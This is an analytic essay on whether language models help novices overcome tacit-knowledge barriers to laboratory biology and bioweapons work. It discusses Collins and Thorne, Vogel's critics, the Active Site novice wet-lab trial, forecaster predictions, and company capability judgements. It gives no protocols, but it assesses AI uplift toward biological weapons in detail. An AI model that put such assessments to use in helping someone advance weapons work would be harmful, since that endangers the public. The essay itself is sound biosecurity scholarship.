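Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, argue that new scientific knowledge begins in conversation within small groups of experts who trust one another. Some of it is later published. Language models learn mainly from what people have written, so they miss those conversations.

Collins and Thorne's main example comes from gravitational wave physics. Collins sent several physicists a paper, written by a physics professor, that attacked the standard design of the detectors. It looked professional, but the physicists recognised it as fringe science and ignored it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, for example, and thought the time for this kind of argument had passed. Collins and Thorne call the ability to make these judgements collective tacit knowledge, and say people acquire it by joining the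 community.

Part of Collins and Thorne's argument supports Vogel's critics. They say that the kind of tacit knowledge the laser builders relied on gets written down as a field matures, although new tacit knowledge keeps appearing at the frontier. They also describe some fields as "hypernormal", meaning that researchers agree so completely on assumptions and procedures that their work consists of solving set puzzles. They say machines could contribute to such a field, and give molecular biology as an example. Hypernormal science still depends on tacit knowledge, but of a kind that people exercise by repeating the same movements, which a machine can in principle copy.

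Few people have done weapons work, and most of them worked in secret. They have rarely published their methods, according to the virologist Jens Kuhn, whom Tucker quotes. If Collins and Thorne are right, language models will therefore probably help more with ordinary molecular biology than with turning its results into a weapon.

In April 2025, Collins and Thorne tested models with a variation on a well-known puzzle. A game show contestant picks one of three boxes, one of which holds a car and the other two goats. After the host opens another box to reveal a goat, the contestant can improve the odds of winning the car by switching. Collins and Thorne set the game after an apocalypse. All 20 models recommended switching, while all ten people who gave usable answers considered that a survivor might prefer the goat. One puzzle cannot show much about laboratory work, and these models are now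 old. Collins and Thorne expected later models to handle the puzzle once people had written about it. If models do improve in this way, what biologists know will be unavailable to them only until biologists write it down.

Experts may not even need to write down what they know for others to learn it. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that language models can find patterns in experts' decisions that the experts have trouble explaining, and turn them into steps for novices. The work is not about biology, and decisions are easier to record than hand movements, but it is a reason not to assume that what was tacit when Vogel interviewed the poliovirus researchers is still tacit. Her cases show what people could not learn from the documents of the time. Somebody would have to repeat the test with current tools to find out whether people could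 learn it now.

### What the two sides mean by "tacit" and "weapon"

Some of the disagreement is about what "tacit" means. When Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley call knowledge tacit, they mean that people acquire it through practice and contact, even if someone could describe parts of it. Brent and McKelvey mean that people cannot easily describe it. A skill that takes a page to explain and a year to learn is tacit on the first definition but not on the second, so the two sides could agree on every fact about it and still disagree about whether it involves a tacit barrier.

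AI companies use "tacit knowledge" in another sense. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a multiple-choice test of "tacit knowledge and troubleshooting" on which every model scored above 63%, the 80th-percentile score among experts with doctorates, though none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. The questions cover obscure facts that someone would normally learn from people in the field or by trying the work. Since each question has a correct answer that fits on a page, the test measures only "weak" tacit knowledge, the kind that people could write down. A high score is evidence that this part of the barrier is falling, but the test does not measure bodily skill or teamwork. Philosophers define tacit knowledge in other ways, and Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can acquire it under one of those definitions.

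The parties also differ over what counts as success. Brent and McKelvey's test case ends with a live virus in a laboratory, whereas the Soviet programme had to produce a reliable weapon in quantity. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley complains that most assessments of AI cover only the first stage, although turning an agent into a weapon takes further stages that each require different skills. Kuhn expected that terrorists who managed to make a virus would probably fail to get any further.

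Suppose a project has four stages and a group has an even chance of completing each. It will complete all four about one time in 16. If a language model made the first stage certain, the group would succeed one time in eight. That doubles its chance of success, but it would still usually fail. These numbers are invented, and real groups can try again after a failure. A model that helped at every stage would have a far larger effect, and a crude attack may need fewer stages, as the Rajneesh poisonings showed.

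Brent and McKelvey want benchmarks that test whether models can guide a user through an entire technical project. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants researchers to watch scientists who use AI in their experiments and record what goes wrong, how the scientists deal with it and what the tools cannot do.

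## Laboratory trials with language models, and Vogel's view of AI

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of virologists on hard questions about troubleshooting laboratory work in their own specialties, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* gives the scores as 43.8% for the model and 22.1% for the virologists.

The virologists got nearly four in five questions wrong, yet they do laboratory work for a living, so their competence must rest largely on something the test does not measure. A written question also describes the problem, whereas people at the bench would first have to notice it and then carry out the answer by hand. Published science is poor preparation for this. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) points out that tests based on images chosen for scientific papers may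 miss the ambiguous images and conflicting observations of everyday laboratory work.

Novices also do much better on digital tasks with a language model's help, a kind of gain researchers call uplift. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based problems. Those with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). To find out whether such a gain carries over to physical work, researchers had to test novices in a laboratory.

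### The Active Site trial

In an early pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried a standard procedure, some with a language model and some without. Ten people are too few to measure the difference reliably.

Active Site, a research nonprofit formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, ran a much larger trial from June to August 2025 and published it in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. It recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. Half came from biological fields. Active Site gave 76 randomly chosen participants access to only the internet, including YouTube, and gave the other 77 access to the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well, with the models' safety filters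 off.

Everyone received safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models, then spent 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Nobody taught them laboratory methods, gave them a protocol or told them which materials to use. They worked alone, could not ask anyone outside for help, and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged their results did not know which group a sample came from.

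The five tasks were standard laboratory work. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three tasks that the researchers called the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three, as did five of the 76 without. If the models had made no difference, a result at least this good for the model group would have occurred by chance about three times in four (P = 0.759).

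More detailed measures slightly favoured the model group, which had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), where 69% succeeded with models and 55% without. That difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 80% and 63%, and the difference was significant. The model group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

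The researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If ten novices in a hundred could complete a task with the internet alone, the best guess is that 14 could do it with a model, but the true number might be anywhere from seven to 26. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

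The trial could easily have missed a useful effect. Its designers assumed that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would complete the core sequence. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what novices could do, but weak evidence that they did not help.

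### What the forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core sequence. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%.

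The 17 virologists made the least accurate forecasts, with medians of 30% and 40%. The 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, expected 8% and 16%. Gooding's remark about skills dropping out of the account may explain why the people who knew the work best were the most wrong about it. Someone who has forgotten how long a technique took to learn will expect too much of a beginner. This explanation is only plausible, since 17 people is a small sample and virologists have little practice at forecasting.

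If it is right, it creates a difficulty for Vogel too, because her method relies on experts to explain how hard their work is. But she asks them about particular failures in their own laboratories, and they should recall those failures better than they can predict a stranger's progress.

Sixty-five of the forecasters answered a second survey after learning the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, while nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% succeeded with models and 5% without. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk in that case was 0.7%, about double the original 0.3%. That increase is small compared with the fivefold gain in laboratory success, which makes sense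 if they thought, as Vogel does, that much else stands between a laboratory result and a disaster.

### Reading the result both ways

Much of this fits Vogel's argument. Each participant had 156 hours, the public internet and all the materials they needed, but 94% did not complete the core sequence. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which suggests that watching someone do the work taught them things that written advice did not. People in the model group rated the models' help lower in week eight than in week two, while people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped. Those who used the models most did no better at cell culture than those who used them least.

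But nine novices did complete the core sequence without a teacher, five of them without a language model. And 42 of the 76 people in the internet group succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard. Cell culture requires keeping everything sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, and students traditionally learn both from a mentor. Vogel accepts that people sometimes manage without personal help, so this result is consistent with her view. It still matters because she wants analysts to ask how long a skill takes to develop, and most of these beginners learned cell culture in a few weeks with some videos.

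Neither reading bears much on Vogel's claims about organisations. Active Site supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, and it set the tasks separately, so nobody had to combine them into a single project. Participants worked alone, so communal tacit knowledge could neither help nor hinder them. A covert group would have to set up its own laboratory and keep its members working together in secret, which should make it less successful than the participants, but it could also give each job to the member best at it, which should help. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly observes that organised groups can pool skills and facilities, while lone actors remain limited by what they can physically do.

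Some of the failures also had less to do with hands-on skill than they first appeared to. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. The models had often given wrong advice, including on parts of the work that anyone could do at a computer. Participants who followed it were likely to fail however skilful they were. Nobody can know how many of them would have succeeded with better advice, since they might have gone wrong later at the bench. But the finding makes the low completion rates weaker evidence of a tacit-knowledge barrier. The trial is also out of date, because models from 2026 no longer made the same mistakes and gave better answers to badly worded questions.

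### Models since the trial

The Active Site result therefore describes the models of mid-2025, which are now well out of date. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-5.6 Sol, released in the summer of 2026, beat every model SecureBio had previously examined on three of four tests of biological knowledge. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with these models. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described such studies as future work, which they expected might show greater uplift. The forecasters were more sceptical. After seeing the 2025 results, they predicted that 7% of a group using models would complete the core sequence in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030.

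The gap exists partly because trials are slow. METR reports that this one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and that companies released four new frontier models during it. METR proposes running a trial about every six months to check whether the quicker written tests can be trusted.

In the meantime, the best evidence about current models comes from the companies that make them. In June 2026, according to the news report *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use Claude Mythos 5 to develop chemical or biological weapons. By September, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that the next version, Claude Mythos 5.1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon (*System Card*, 2026). It also judged that the model could not replace rare experts,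 whom the company regards as the limiting factor in developing new weapons. Under its own safety framework, OpenAI likewise treated GPT-5.6 as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry.

These are judgements about what a model could do for someone, not measurements of how often that person would succeed. They are still a clear change from 2025, and critics such as Brent and McKelvey can fairly cite them. Vogel could reply that Anthropic's higher threshold concerns individual talent, while a weapons programme also needs people who can work together. A malicious user may also get less help than a model is capable of giving. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the public version, Fable, has strong biology safeguards and organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

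Anthropic had teams use Mythos 5.2, released in November, on demanding research scenarios for 16 hours, and graders marked their reports. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. In each of two scenarios, at least 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2. But no report scored more than three out of ten for feasibility. Anthropic found the model very good at searching the literature and computation, but poor at judging which technical details mattered.

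Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) found a similar weakness with a different kind of test. In *LabBench*, they took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories, gave AI agents the evidence available at the time, and asked them to choose the next experiment. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, and the best two met about 41% of the marking criteria. A one-sentence hint often showed that the agent had the relevant knowledge but had not used it. This is close to what Collins called mismatched salience, where the information exists but nobody is paying attention to it. However, the marking was based on each laboratory's actual decision, and another choice may sometimes have been as good.

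A larger study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found a similar pattern among working scientists, who use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory, according to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. That could change if machines take over more of the handling. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a system in which language models directed a two-armed robot that grew cells about as well as people do by hand. A group would still have to obtain such a machine and keep it working.

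### Vogel on AI

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* lists Vogel on its advisory board, together with Jens Kuhn, the virologist who doubted that terrorists who made a virus would get any further. The board advised on the trial's design, considered the ethical risks of publishing the results, and authorised publication. Vogel is not one of the paper's authors, so its conclusions are not necessarily hers.

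Vogel set out her own position in a short article for Centrum Balticum, a Finnish think tank, in January 2026. The article mentions three worries that others have raised: that AI could help design new weapons, that automated laboratories could produce them on demand, and that language models could give more people the information to work with dangerous pathogens. She accepts that AI "can be a concern for bioweapons development" but thinks the possibility "remains distant". She adds that the combination of AI and biotechnology is complicated and will take time to study.

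The article gives no argument for "distant". The word is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's judgement eight months later if it applies to any help towards making a known weapon. It is easier to defend if Vogel means bioweapons development in her usual sense, which includes production, testing and the organisation needed to carry them out. No trial has measured how much a language model helps with these.

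Most of the article is about a different use of AI, by officials trying to detect weapons programmes. AI in intelligence analysis has been one of Vogel's main subjects since about 2021, according to her Arizona State University curriculum vitae. She thinks AI could help governments check what countries declare under the treaty banning biological weapons, search publications, purchasing records and satellite images for signs of illicit work, and give early warning of unusual outbreaks. But AI systems work with information that someone has quantified or written down, so they are "not useful for evaluating the tacit dimensions of weapons work". She also thinks they are poor at inferring what a government or group intends, and warns that an adversary could corrupt their data. She recommends pairing AI with human analysts, and criticises the habit of looking for a technological fix.

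Vogel is applying the argument of her earlier work to a new tool. A purchasing record can show that a group has bought a machine, but not whether anyone there can use it or whether its members trust one another's results. But Vogel may underestimate what written records can reveal. Publications show who has worked with whom, for how long and in whose laboratory. An AI system could collect this evidence from far more documents than a person could read, though someone who understands laboratory work would still have to interpret it.
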